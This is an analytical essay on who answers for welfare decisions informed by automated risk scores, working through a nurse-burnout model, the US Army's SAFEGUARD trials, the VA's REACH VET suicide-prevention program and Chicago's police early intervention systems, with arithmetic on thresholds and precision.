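# Accountability when automated assessment tools inform decisions about personnel welfare

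## Welfare decisions, automated assessments and accountability

A personnel welfare decision is one an institution makes that affects the health, safety, support or livelihood of someone who works or serves in it. Armies, police forces, hospitals and companies have always made such decisions, and many now use automated assessments to inform them. An automated assessment is a score, rank, category or written judgement that software produces about a person. The software may apply a simple rule, such as counting overtime hours, or use a machine-learning model that derives its own rule from past records. Accountability for these decisions is a duty to explain and justify them to someone who can question them and impose consequences.

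### The decisions and the tools

An offer of care gives someone access to a counsellor, a doctor or a lighter workload for a week, and the person can usually refuse it. A change of duty moves the person to other hours, tasks or postings. A fitness-for-duty decision determines whether a soldier may deploy or a police officer may carry a weapon. Leave decisions grant, refuse or sometimes impose time off. Dismissal is also a welfare decision when health is a factor, as when an employer dismisses someone whose illness has reduced their output.

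Risk models estimate how likely it is that a person has a problem or will develop one. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Key Predictors and Developing a Machine Learning Model for Nurse Burnout*, trained one on questionnaires from 1,391 Chinese nurses. It uses twelve facts about a nurse, including years in the job, weekly night-shift hours and how well she gets on with colleagues, to estimate her probability of burnout, the exhaustion and detachment that follow prolonged stress at work. A probability above 0.527 puts her in the high-risk tier. Such a cutoff is called a threshold, and an institution flags people whose scores reach it. Li and colleagues want hospitals to build the model into their personnel systems so that managers can adjust schedules and offer psychological support.

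Early-warning systems run continuously on records that the institution already holds. Martin, Maunder and Strudwick (2026), in *Fixing Work, Not Workers*, propose an "at risk for burnout" dashboard for Canadian hospitals. It would combine patient records with data on rotas, overtime, absences and refused requests for time off. They want leaders to repair working conditions, though the dashboard could single out individuals as well as wards. Work records alone may not predict burnout well. *A machine learning approach to behavioral signals of burnout* (2026) reports that models using only activity logs from electronic health records separated burned-out doctors from the rest with a score of about 0.58 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose to about 0.83 when researchers added earlier burnout results or personal traits. An institution that wants a usable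 warning therefore has a reason to collect more intimate data.

Productivity scores compare a worker's output with a benchmark. Wearables collect data on workers' bodies and behaviour. For example, a policy paper by Patrick Briône for the British workplace advice service Acas describes a National Health Service (NHS) trial of devices that analyse how staff communicate, where they move and what psychological state they are in. Language-model summaries condense a file of notes, messages and supervisors' reports into a few paragraphs, so the reader sees a written judgement, often without a number.

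### When help costs the person something

An organisation can use an assessment supportively, to offer help, or adversely, to restrict, discipline, rank down or dismiss someone. Briône observes that a good manager could use a performance monitor to find the workers who need extra support, while a bad one could use the same monitor to get rid of the bottom 10%. For him, the ethical difference lies in the use. However, a single decision can be both supportive and adverse.

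A hypothetical nurse in an NHS hospital works three twelve-hour weekday shifts a week, two of them at night. The hospital's tool flags her as at risk of burnout, and her manager takes her off nights, citing her welfare. *Balancing the rota* (Dall'Ora, Barker and colleagues, 2026) reports that most staff earn time plus 30% for night work under the national pay terms. Guidance for managers at the Belfast Trust, a public health-care provider in Northern Ireland, ties the weekday premium to hours worked between 8pm and 6am, so she loses it when she moves to day shifts. If her basic rate is £20 an hour, she was earning £720 a week plus £144 in night premium, and the change cuts her pay by a sixth.

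Dall'Ora and colleagues asked 1,449 British nurses to choose between hypothetical rotas and found that they most disliked working only nights, which gives the manager some support. On average, they wanted about 29% more pay to accept only nights. This nurse worked a mixture of days and nights, for which the figure was about 12%, and her premium added 20% to her basic pay. By this rough measure, the premium the manager took away was more than enough to compensate her for the nights. Averages from hypothetical choices cannot settle one person's case, and an exhausted nurse may need protection that she would not choose. Dall'Ora and colleagues also note that some nurses work nights for the higher pay or to avoid paying for daytime childcare, and a manager who has only the score would not know whether either reason applied to this nurse.

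A flag would also not show that night shifts were the cause of a nurse's difficulty. In the model that Li and colleagues built, relations with colleagues were about ten times as important as night-shift hours (0.178 against 0.017 on their measure of importance), though they surveyed each nurse only once and decline to draw causal conclusions. A hospital with a similar tool could take night shifts away from someone whose real difficulty is the atmosphere on the ward. Li and colleagues favoured a model that catches as many burned-out nurses as possible, reasoning that a false alarm leads only to a brief interview and does no harm. That reasoning is sound if only an interview follows, but a false alarm can cost £144 a week once a flag can change a rota.

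A rule against adverse use would not necessarily cover the nurse's case. Benoit (2026), in *AI revolution needed before a crisis in employee health*, argues that an algorithm cannot determine fitness for work, and that employers should keep individual health information apart from hiring, promotion, discipline and performance decisions. These limits are more notable because he runs a company that makes AI screening products, and so has an interest in the practice. But the nurse's manager, who changed a rota and meant it kindly, did none of the things Benoit warns against.

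### The chain of people

Several people had a part in what happened to her, and the same posts recur in most institutions that use such tools.

| Person | Part in the decision | What that person can say about the nurse |
|---|---|---|
| Data owner | Keeps the rota, absence and survey records that feed the tool | The records were accurate, and my office scores nobody |
| Vendor | Builds or supplies the tool | The tool estimates risk and recommends no change of shift |
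| Official who sets the threshold | Chooses the score at which a flag goes out | I set one number for the whole staff and never saw her name |
| Decision-maker (her manager) | Decides with the assessment in front of them | The tool flagged her, and I could hardly ignore it |
| Appeal reviewer | Reconsiders the decision after she challenges it | The manager followed the procedure, so I had no ground to interfere |
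| Outside auditor | Examines the tool and its use across many cases | I had no part in her case |

The first five can each say that the decision was not theirs, and none of them has to lie to say it.

AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, describes a labour dispute at Amazon in its report *People analytics in the workplace*. Amazon's attorney said the company had fired hundreds of workers at one warehouse, in little over a year, for missing productivity quotas. Amazon called its criteria entirely objective because the production system issued warnings and termination notices automatically, "with no input from supervisors". AlgorithmWatch replies that Amazon's managers had set the benchmarks. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this way of shifting blame onto a computer "computer as scapegoat". *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer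 and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, counts it among four barriers to accountability that machine learning has made worse.

AlgorithmWatch's reply applies equally to the hospital official who chose the threshold. It shows that a person made part of the decision, but not what that person is responsible for or in which sense.

### Four senses of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished the senses of "responsibility" with a story about a drunken sea captain, which Karin Boxer reproduces in her chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The man's role as captain made him responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship because he caused it. Doctors judged him sane and therefore responsible for his actions. Courts then held him criminally and civilly responsible, and he is morally responsible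 for the deaths. The captain himself said that winter storms were responsible, but although a storm can cause a wreck, it cannot be put on trial.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) adopt Hart's scheme in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*. They assume that the people involved are of sound mind and give tests for the remaining four senses of responsibility.

Causing an outcome is the easiest test to meet. A person, thing or event is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. The nurse's rota data, the vendor's model, the threshold, the manager's order and the software itself all meet this test. The appeal reviewer caused the loss of pay to continue but did not cause the initial loss.

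Holding a role means having the tasks and duties that come with a post. Porter and colleagues ask that these be clear, suited to the context, achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. *What's my role?* (2024), on safety-critical AI systems, lists ways a duty can be misallocated: nobody has it, two people have it, or the person who has it hasn't been told. In the invented hospital, it may be nobody's job to check how a change of shift affects pay, in which case the nurse would be £144 short even if everyone performed their role perfectly.

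Legal liability depends on what local law requires of institutions and vendors. To prove negligence in common-law countries such as England and the United States, a claimant must show that the other party owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. An employer may also be liable for an employee's fault, even if the employer did nothing wrong.

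Moral blame requires more than causation. According to Porter and colleagues, the person must have been able to choose otherwise, been in a position to foresee the consequences, and fallen short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that people owe one another. The manager was free to leave the rota alone and could have learned about the premium by asking. The data owner could hardly have foreseen any of it. Philosophers call a harm for which no person seems to meet such conditions a responsibility gap.

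Software can cause things and perform tasks, but Porter and colleagues hold that it can be neither liable nor blameworthy, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act differently. If the manager tells the nurse that the system decided, the manager has named one of the causes but has not said whose task the decision was, who is liable for it or who is to blame.

### Accountability as a duty to answer

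The nurse may not care who is to blame. She wants someone to tell her why she lost her nights, and to give them back if the reason is bad. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the institutions of the European Union, describes the relationship she needs. An actor has an obligation to explain and justify his or her conduct to a forum. The forum can put questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a person, such as a superior, or a body, such as a court. Researchers on algorithms still work from this model, as *Accountability Capture* (2025) does in its study of record-keeping for AI oversight. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" for something else, namely deserving blame.)

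The definition is deliberately narrow and excludes much of what institutions call accountability. If the hospital publishes a description of its burnout tool, that is transparency, which Bovens regards as a precondition of accountability, but it does not oblige anyone to answer to a particular forum. Consulting staff before buying the tool is participation, which comes before the conduct that someone would have to justify. Even when the manager explains the decision to the nurse, this is not accountability, because she can do nothing with the explanation.

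Some scholars would accept reporting and debate as enough for accountability. Bovens also requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only passing on information. He avoids the word "sanction" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who often cannot punish anyone but still secure redress. Consequences include fines, disciplinary measures and bad publicity, as well as the power to block or amend a decision, which matters most to the nurse.

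Bovens also addresses the difficulty of the five disclaimers, which he calls the problem of many hands. A forum can treat the organisation as a single actor, so that the hospital answers for the outcome whoever did what. It can call the person at the top, who answers to the forum for everyone and questions subordinates internally. It can hold any member answerable for the whole, which Bovens thinks defensible only in special cases such as a small cabinet. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, which he considers fairest, though the forum then has to find out who contributed what. For the nurse, it is probably sensible to combine two of these, so that the hospital answers to her and each member of staff answers within the hospital for their own part. The vendor fits poorly into this arrangement because it is outside the hospital's chain of command, and its contract is with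 the hospital, so it does not normally owe her contractual duties.

Bovens lists political, legal, administrative, professional and social forums, and a hospital faces most of them, including courts, inspectors, professional regulators and perhaps a union. They look for different things, and a hospital can satisfy several of them without anyone having heard from the nurse. Her manager might report to the hospital's board that the tool flagged forty staff, including her, and that all forty received help. Cooper and colleagues argue that people harmed by faulty conduct, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) goes further and makes the public a third party to the relationship, alongside the actor and the forum. Within the hospital, the nurse can turn to the appeal reviewer, who is a forum in Bovens's sense if they can question the manager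 and restore her shifts. If the reviewer may only confirm that the manager followed the procedure, she would have to look for a forum outside the hospital.

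## How a risk score selects people for help

Before a manager receives a flag, other people have chosen which records to use, which event to predict and what score triggers a flag. Researchers have described two American suicide-prevention systems in enough detail to trace these choices from the records to the first contact. The US Army is testing one on serving soldiers. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run the other, REACH VET, since 2017. REACH VET covers VA patients who are veterans, not serving personnel, but unlike the Army's system it has years of published results.

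### From a soldier's records to a score

US soldiers fill in a yearly health questionnaire, the Periodic Health Assessment, which asks about suicidal thoughts, and they usually see a health provider afterwards. Naifeh, Edwards and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting suicide attempts among US Army soldiers*, studied 1,042,796 of these assessments, covering 452,473 soldiers between 2014 and 2019. Soldiers who had denied being suicidal accounted for 95% of the attempts in the six months after an assessment. Almost all soldiers (99.8%) deny it, according to Mason (2025), in *USU Study Leverages Machine Learning to Improve Suicide Risk Detection in Soldiers*. Some keep quiet because they fear for their careers.

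Naifeh and colleagues therefore built a model on medical and personnel records that the Army already held, including health-care history, demographics and service details. They used a method called LASSO, which assigns each fact a weight. It finds the weights that best fit past suicide attempts while penalizing their total size, so facts that contribute little get a weight of zero and drop out. For each soldier, the model adds up the weighted facts and converts the total into a score, which is the probability of a suicide attempt within six months. Adding other data, such as aptitude-test results and social conditions where the soldier lived before enlisting, did not significantly improve the predictions. More intimate data improved the burnout models in hospitals, but an institution cannot assume they will do so elsewhere.

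The usual measure of such a model is the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen assessment that preceded an attempt has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that did not. The Army model's AUC was 0.794, so it would rank about 79 in 100 such pairs correctly. The curve plots the share of attempts that each possible threshold would catch against the share of other assessments that it would flag by mistake. The AUC therefore summarises all thresholds, including those that no army would use. It does not reflect how common attempts are.

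Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn the scores into a list. Naifeh and colleagues report that the 25% of soldiers with the highest scores accounted for 69.5% of the attempts. If the threshold selected only that group, the other 30.5% would be missed cases, meaning attempts by soldiers the tool did not flag.

### The SAFEGUARD trials

In January 2026 the Army began to test what it could do for soldiers with high scores. The programme, SAFEGUARD, consists of three trials. Nassif, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEGUARD*, describe them:

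- Level Up teaches life skills to soldiers arriving at their first posting and does not use a score to choose them.
- Operation Life Force offers remote group training to soldiers with high scores at their annual assessment.
- Pathfinding provides six months of individual case management to high-risk soldiers who have just left psychiatric hospital care. In the year after such a discharge, a soldier's risk of suicide is more than 14 times that of the Army as a whole.

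Fort Hood in Texas is enrolling soldiers in the first two trials, and Pathfinding is recruiting nationwide, according to Health.mil's *Suicide prevention initiative SAFEGUARD intends to 'connect warfighters with skills and support'*. The models for Operation Life Force and Pathfinding run daily on the military health system's data platform, so the trial teams can approach a soldier without delay.

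Operation Life Force recruits with a newer model than the one in the 2025 study. In *A Machine Learning Approach to Identifying Soldiers in the U.S. Army*, Paine, Maggio and colleagues trained several algorithms on 1,932,243 assessments and pooled their results to predict suicide attempts and suicide deaths separately over 24 months. The 10% of assessments with the highest scores for attempts preceded 46.5% of the attempts, and the 5% with the highest scores for death preceded about 18.5% of the suicides. Together the two groups cover 11.9% of assessments, so about 3.1% fall into both. That is roughly three-fifths of the high-scoring group for death but less than a third of the high-scoring group for attempts. Being female or young raised the score for an attempt, while being male or non-Hispanic white raised the score for death. Whoever chooses which event to predict therefore also decides,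 in part, whether more men or more women receive help.

Operation Life Force teaches skills from an established therapy for suicidal patients, but presents them as "mental toughness" training rather than suicide prevention. Participants write a mental toughness action plan where a patient would write a suicide safety plan. Nassif and colleagues chose this framing to reduce stigma, and it may well bring in soldiers who would refuse to go to a clinic. If the Army made the course routine, however, it would have to decide whether to tell participants that they were selected using a suicide risk score. Soldiers who don't know about the score can't point out errors in the records used to calculate it.

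The trials follow soldiers for twelve months, so complete results cannot arrive before 2027. Nassif and colleagues also acknowledge that the soldiers at highest risk are not necessarily those the training would help most. Better prediction would not solve this problem, because a risk score estimates what will happen to a soldier, not how much a course or a case manager could change it.

### REACH VET, from the monthly list to the phone call

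VA uses one model for all its patients, with far fewer variables. Government Executive's *Inside VA's yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* reports that Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor of health policy who also worked on the Army models, cut an earlier set of 381 variables to 61. These include recent suicide attempts, emergency visits, certain prescriptions, and diagnoses such as depression. Every month the model scores everyone who has used VA health care in the previous two years, and VA flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each facility.

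McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* sets out what staff must then do. A coordinator at the facility opens the list on a dashboard, identifies the clinician best placed to act and alerts them. The clinician reviews the veteran's care, considers ways to strengthen it and contacts the veteran. The conversation has no script, but the clinician tells the veteran that the system has identified an elevated risk, offers resources and asks what would help. The coordinator and the clinician both record their steps in the medical file.

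At first, staff did not try to contact every flagged veteran. In March 2017 they tried to contact 43% and reached 74% of those, or about a third of all flagged veterans. By September 2021 they tried to contact 99% and reached 89% of those.

It is hard to measure whether the calls help, because the model tends to flag people in a crisis, and many of them would improve anyway. To account for this, VA analysts McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021) compared two groups in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*. They measured how outcomes changed between the six months before the flag and the six months after for veterans whom REACH VET flagged in 2017 and 2018. They then ran the model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and measured the same change for the veterans it would have flagged. To remove general trends,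 they subtracted the changes among veterans just below the threshold in each period.

Flagged veterans completed more appointments, had fewer psychiatric admissions and were more likely to receive a new safety plan. Their probability of a documented suicide attempt fell by 0.05 relative to the comparison groups, or by 0.02 before adjustment for age and sex. The groups' trends already differed slightly before the flag, so the estimate is less reliable than one from a randomised trial. McCarthy and colleagues found no effect on deaths by suicide.

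In a longer follow-up, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) also found no association between the programme and suicide deaths after 6, 12 or 24 months. Their estimate at 24 months is compatible with anything from a 32% reduction in the suicide rate to a 24% increase. They calculate that detecting a 10% difference over a year would take about 1.4 million patients, several times the number they had, so they could have missed a modest benefit. Nassif and colleagues judge the programme more harshly, calling its record on deaths a failure, and suggest this may be because it identifies people without prescribing any particular treatment. They therefore argue for pairing each SAFEGUARD model with its own intervention, though several of them designed those interventions and have a stake in the comparison.

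### Women's risks and version 2.0

In 2024 the Fuller Project, a non-profit newsroom, examined the variables in the REACH VET model and found that it prioritised white men and ignored survivors of sexual violence (The Markup, *VA uses a suicide prevention algorithm to decide who gets extra help*, 2024). When Senator Jon Tester introduced a bill to force VA to overhaul the model, The Markup (2024) reported that it favoured veterans who were "divorced and male" or "widowed and male" but no group of women.

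VA could defend the weights on statistical grounds. Men are more likely than women to die by suicide, and a model trained on past deaths will reflect that. But a model can perform well on the whole population and still be poor at identifying women at risk. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* reports that one in three women veterans and one in fifty male veterans tell a VA provider they experienced military sexual trauma. The original model included neither this trauma nor violence by a partner, although both are associated with a higher risk of suicide among women veterans.

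VA put version 2.0 into use in June 2025. It takes account of military sexual trauma and partner violence and no longer uses race or ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model with 650 predictors that its developers built from the records of more than 7 million veterans. They report that it identifies more cases and performs equitably across demographic groups, but these results concern only how well it predicts. The evaluations of attempts and deaths all studied the first version, so they cannot show whether the revision has prevented deaths among women or anyone else.

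### How often a flag is right

A manager or clinician who receives a flag needs to know how likely the event is for that person, which the AUC does not measure. *Machine Learning Applications Related to Suicide in Military and Veterans* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 studies and found that AUC was the most common measure, typically 0.80 to 0.85. Many of the studies left out the figures that separate false alarms from missed cases, such as precision, the share of flagged people to whom the event happens.

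Anyone can work out precision from three numbers. The base rate is how often the event happens in the whole group over a given period. The other two are the share of events that occur among flagged people and the share of people flagged. In a group of *N* people with base rate *b*, there will be *bN* events. If the list captures a share *c* of them, it contains *cbN* events. If the list covers a share *f* of the group, it contains *fN* people. Dividing the first by the second removes *N*:

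**precision = base rate × share of events captured ÷ share of people flagged**

Kessler told Government Executive that the people in REACH VET's top 0.1% account for 2% to 3% of VA suicides. If that share is 2.5% and, for illustration, 30 in every 100,000 people die by suicide in a year, the tool flags 100 of the 100,000, and those 100 account for an average of 0.75 deaths (2.5% of 30). The precision is therefore 0.75%, meaning that about one flagged person in 133 dies by suicide within the year. On average, more than 29 of the 30 deaths occur among people the tool did not flag.

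Measured results agree with the formula. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* (Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk, 2025) reconstructed the scores for five months of 2018. In an average month, the model flagged 6,276 of 6.28 million patients, and 3.4 of the 179 suicides in the following 30 days were among them. The list captured 1.9% of the deaths, with a precision of 0.054%. That is far below 0.75% mainly because it covers one month instead of a year, and a precision figure means little without its period. The number of flags also limits precision. With 179 deaths and 6,276 flags, even a perfect model could not have exceeded about 2.85%.

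The choice of event matters even more. When Harris and colleagues counted attempts as well as deaths, the precision of the same list rose from 0.054% to 5.2%, because attempts are much more common and the list captured a larger share of them. The list still missed 85.5% of the attempts and deaths combined.

For the Army model, the formula gives 69.5 ÷ 25, so a flagged soldier is about 2.8 times as likely as the average soldier to attempt suicide within six months. Calculating the model's precision also requires a base rate. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 in every 100,000 soldiers attempt suicide in six months. The table compares the model with the questionnaire, on which about 0.2% of soldiers disclose suicidal thoughts. Those soldiers account for 5% of attempts.

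| Whom the Army contacts | Soldiers on the list | Attempts among them | Precision | Missed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Those who disclose suicidal thoughts | 200 | 10 | 5% | 190 |
| The top 25% by score | 25,000 | 139 | 0.56% | 61 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 200 | 0.2% | 0 |

Paine and colleagues call soldiers' self-reports uninformative for predicting risk, but this is true only of denials, which nearly every soldier gives. On these figures, a soldier who discloses suicidal thoughts is about 25 times as likely as the average soldier to make an attempt, a much stronger signal than a place in the model's top quarter. The model does flag most of the soldiers who make an attempt after disclosing nothing, but its list is 125 times as long as the list of those who disclose. An army that used the score instead of asking soldiers about suicidal thoughts would lose its most precise warning.

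### Who sets the threshold, and who answers for missed cases

A lower threshold catches more of the people who are in danger but also flags more of those who are not. An institution can't choose a threshold from the arithmetic alone, because the right balance depends on what the flag leads to. *Predicting firearm suicide among US Army veterans transitioning from active service* (2026) reports that a general suicide model did better with the highest threshold and a firearm-specific model with lower ones, and that the best threshold might differ between interventions.

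VA had a statistical reason for choosing the top 0.1%. Early work showed that this group's suicide rate was about 30 times that of patients overall. But risk does not drop sharply just below that cutoff. In the 2021 evaluation, 0.28% of the flagged veterans died by suicide within six months, compared with 0.16% of those between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3%. Including this second group would have roughly tripled the length of the list and added people with more than half the risk of those already on it. Either cutoff is statistically defensible, but the longer list would require staff to make more calls.

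Staffing therefore strongly influences the threshold. In *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, Meerwijk, Finlay and Harris (2025) tested a new model for veterans with criminal-justice involvement. They kept the number of flags the same so that the comparison would not assume more work for clinicians or more resources. Coordinators told Government Executive that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to pursue veterans who did not respond. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, had already concluded in *VA Suicide Prevention Teams* (2021) that VA's staffing benchmark for these teams might not reflect what facilities needed, and that VA had not evaluated how the growth of its programmes affected the teams' workload.

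Flagging a fixed percentage of patients also ranks them against one another. Each facility flags the 0.1% of its patients with the highest risk scores, so a veteran could be flagged at one hospital but not, with the same score, at another where more patients are seriously ill. The list would stay the same length even if every patient's risk doubled.

The people who make these choices work at some distance from the staff who call the people selected. VA's national suicide-prevention leadership sets the percentage, and Congress and the department decide how much to spend on staff. In SAFEGUARD, the research team decides which scores qualify a soldier for a trial. If the Army adopts the programme, an official will take over that decision, and the Army ought to name that official before the first routine list goes out.

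Responsibility for flagged veterans is fairly clear. A coordinator and a clinician each have defined tasks, and the medical file shows whether they did them. Veterans below the threshold still receive ordinary care, and Meerwijk and colleagues point out that VA's clinical guideline covers suicidal patients whether or not the model flags them. But nobody has the task of explaining why a veteran who died was not on the list, and the clinician and the coordinator can both say they were never notified about that veteran.

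Mark Bovens's suggestion of judging each person by their own contribution offers a workable way to divide responsibility here. A clinician should answer for missing signs of danger in a patient they were treating. Developers should answer for cases the model missed because they left out a known risk, as happened with sexual trauma in the first version of REACH VET. The officials who chose the length of the list should answer for the patients a longer list would have included. If they lacked the staff for a longer list, those who set the budget should answer with them. So far journalists, GAO and members of Congress have done most of the questioning, and they have asked about groups of veterans. A veteran the tool passes over isn't notified, and so has nothing to appeal.

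### What a weak prediction can justify

Matthew Spittal and colleagues analysed 53 studies and concluded that machine-learning predictions of suicide and self-harm are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to prioritise, according to the science news service Scimex (2025). On precision alone, REACH VET's figures support this conclusion. But whether a weak prediction is good enough depends on what an institution does with it.

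Suppose acting on a flag brings an average benefit *B* to a person who would otherwise die, and does harm *H* to a person who would not. With precision *p*, acting does more good than harm when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. At a precision of 0.75%, the benefit has to be more than 132 times the harm, because there are about 132 false alarms for every death on the list. *B* must also account for the chance that the action fails, which is high for most suicide-prevention measures.

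A phone call can pass this test. It takes a clinician's time and may unsettle someone who was coping, but the veteran can decline it, and many people on the list have serious problems even if they will never attempt suicide. Almost anyone would accept 132 unnecessary conversations for a call with a one-in-a-hundred chance of preventing a death. There is no evidence that REACH VET prevents deaths, so the case for it now rests on the fall in documented suicide attempts, which the score also predicts with much higher precision. That is enough to justify calling people, but not to assume that the calls save lives.

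Removal from duty fails the test by a wide margin. A soldier who loses a posting, or a police officer who loses a weapon and the work that goes with it, also loses pay, standing and sometimes a career. On the same figures, a force that removed everyone on the list would remove about 132 people for each one who would have died, and would leave in post more than 97% of those who went on to kill themselves. Others in the force would also learn to hide their difficulties.

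A commander has a good argument for keeping a soldier in immediate danger away from firearms for a few weeks, because a death is irreversible and the restriction is not. But a risk score cannot establish that the danger is immediate. It ranks people by their likelihood of an event over a month, six months or two years, largely from records of past events. A clinician who calls the soldier can ask about present intentions, recent losses and access to a weapon, and can recommend a temporary restriction if the answers warrant one. The restriction would then be based on what the clinician learned about this soldier, which the soldier can dispute, and the flag would only have prompted the call.

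## When the same assessment can lead to help or to discipline

In American police departments, early intervention systems search personnel records for officers who seem likely to get into trouble, so that they can be offered counselling or retraining before they do. The person who acts on the flag is often the officer's own supervisor, who can also report the officer for misconduct. By contrast, a clinician who calls a soldier about a risk score does not decide the soldier's next promotion. *Early Intervention Systems* (Russek and Fitzpatrick, 2021) explains that a department cannot simply punish officers for what a model predicts, so the interventions are usually supportive. But the model relies largely on complaints of misconduct, and officers have reason to wonder what else their superiors will do with its predictions.

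### Chicago's Officer Support System

Chicago's police union blocked an early warning system in the 1990s. The department later dropped another tool after two years because officers felt it targeted them unfairly and led to hostile questioning. In 2016 the University of Chicago Crime Lab, a research centre, began work with the police on a new one, the Officer Support System. Since 2019, a federal court order to reform Chicago's police, known as a consent decree, has required such a system. The Crime Lab's pilot began in one South Side district in September 2020.

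The Crime Lab examined hundreds of data points and found that complaints and uses of force were the most informative, according to Madeline Buckley's *New Chicago PD program to use data to flag officers who need intervention* (2020), a *Chicago Tribune* report. The Chicago Police Department's *Officer Support System (OSS)* (2021), a draft directive that the department never finalised, describes how the system was meant to run. The system held each officer's arrests, uses of force, complaints and their outcomes, disciplinary history, awards, training and sick leave. Every month an algorithm looked for officers with a raised risk of a proven excessive-force complaint, a suspension, an off-duty complaint, or a complaint about domestic or substance abuse.

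An analyst in a central support unit received the flag first and sent it to an area representative, who assigned it to a lieutenant or commanding officer. That person chose a supervisor, normally the flagged officer's immediate one. So at least four people would know about the flag before the officer had a chance to discuss it. Within fourteen days of the officer learning of the flag, the supervisor had to hold a private conversation with the officer about the records behind it. The supervisor then wrote an action plan, which had to record "potential underlying stressors". If the officer moved to another district, the new commander had fourteen days to look up any earlier flags.

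The draft gave officers some protection by letting them ask for a different supervisor and keeping the system separate from performance evaluations, but it included no procedure for them to contest a flag. The analyst could declare a flag invalid only if it duplicated an earlier one based on the same data. If a clerk had entered another officer's complaint in the file by mistake, the resulting flag would still have counted as valid.

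The system never spread beyond the pilot district. In a 2022 letter, the Crime Lab's director told the police superintendent that it had been ready for the whole city since May 2021, according to WTTW News' *System Designed to Alert Chicago Police Brass About Officers With Multiple Complaints* (2023). She added that staff did not seem to deal with alerts promptly even in the pilot district, and that the department had moved many of the support unit's staff to field assignments.

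Chicago has since scrapped the system, as the same broadcaster reported in *Chicago Paid $2.7M for System Designed to Flag Officers With Multiple Complaints* (2026). The department plans to launch a replacement from the vendor Benchmark Analytics by the end of June 2027. The city's procurement office told reporters it had no records of how the vendor was chosen. The department expects to flag about 4% of its 12,312 employees a year, or roughly 490 people, and says it will not use the new system for discipline or promotion.

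That promise may be hard to keep. *April Progress Report* (O'Malley, 2026), a memo from the police chief of staff, describes a platform that will combine statistical predictions with alerts from the department's older fixed rules. The same platform will manage both wellness assistance and supervisory intervention, and the project team is also developing procedures for "accountability measures." When O'Malley wrote the memo, the department had not finished the policy that would govern all this.

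### What a misconduct score can predict

In *Predicting Police Misconduct*, Stoddard, Fitzpatrick and Ludwig (2024) tested models similar to the one the Crime Lab built for Chicago, using 113,768 yearly records of the city's officers from 2010 to 2018. Their main model estimates whether an officer will have a sustained complaint of on-duty misconduct in the next two years. A complaint is sustained when investigators find that the alleged events happened and broke department policy. The model consists of many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it.

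On average, 1.9% of officers had such a complaint within two years. Among the 2% with the highest scores, about 250 officers a year, the figure was 10.8%. Stoddard and colleagues' research summary, *Understanding and Improving Early Intervention Systems* (2024), reports that this group accounts for 10% of all on-duty misconduct. A department that flagged only these officers would miss about nine-tenths of the misconduct, and about nine in ten of its flags would be false alarms.

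Some of those officers may have committed misconduct that nobody proved. When Stoddard and colleagues counted a wider range of misconduct, 30% to 40% of flagged officers had a later incident. But a department could not use that figure to justify suspensions, because the figure includes allegations that nobody upheld. At a precision of 10.8%, an action does more good than harm only if it helps an officer heading for proven misconduct more than eight times as much as it harms one who is not. A training course could meet that condition. Suspension would take off duty about eight officers who would not go on to have a sustained complaint for each one who would.

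A department can get most of this predictive power without machine learning. Flagging the 5% of officers with the highest model scores would identify 22.2% of those who went on to have a sustained complaint. Flagging the same number of officers with the most complaints over the previous two years would identify 16.4%, and choosing at random would identify 5%. The researchers estimate that the simple ranking would cost about $500,000 to build, and the model as much as $5 million. The ranking also helps accountability, because officers can count their own complaints and point out a wrong entry. They could hardly do that with the full model, which uses about 800 variables.

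Officers often object that such systems penalise hard work, since someone who makes more arrests has more chances to attract complaints. To test this, Stoddard and colleagues predicted each officer's score from assignment and activity, then flagged those whose actual scores most exceeded the prediction. Of the 632 officers on the original list each year, 456 were still flagged after this adjustment, which also made the list less accurate. Busy officers do score somewhat higher, but activity and assignment explain only 41% of the variation in scores.

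The effects of a second model, for off-duty misconduct, depend heavily on how its scores are used. When set to flag 2% of officers, it flagged 3.6% of Black officers and 1.4% of white officers. The flags were about equally accurate, since roughly a quarter of the flagged officers in each group later had an off-duty complaint. If flagged officers receive effective support, Black officers are more likely to receive it, which Stoddard and colleagues suggest might narrow the difference in misconduct. If flagged officers are restricted instead, Black officers face restrictions at more than twice the rate of white officers, and most of those restricted would have had no complaint.

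### Unproven complaints

Chicago's investigators sustained only 3.1% of on-duty complaints between 2010 and 2018, so a department has to decide whether its system should also count complaints that were not sustained. Stoddard and colleagues built one model from all earlier complaints and another from sustained complaints alone. When each flagged 5% of officers, the model using all complaints identified 16.1% of those who later had a sustained complaint, and the model using only sustained complaints identified 8.6%. Their summary describes flags based only on sustained complaints as "not much better than random guessing". That is slightly too harsh, since random flags would identify 5%. Still, using only sustained complaints loses about two-thirds of the improvement over chance.

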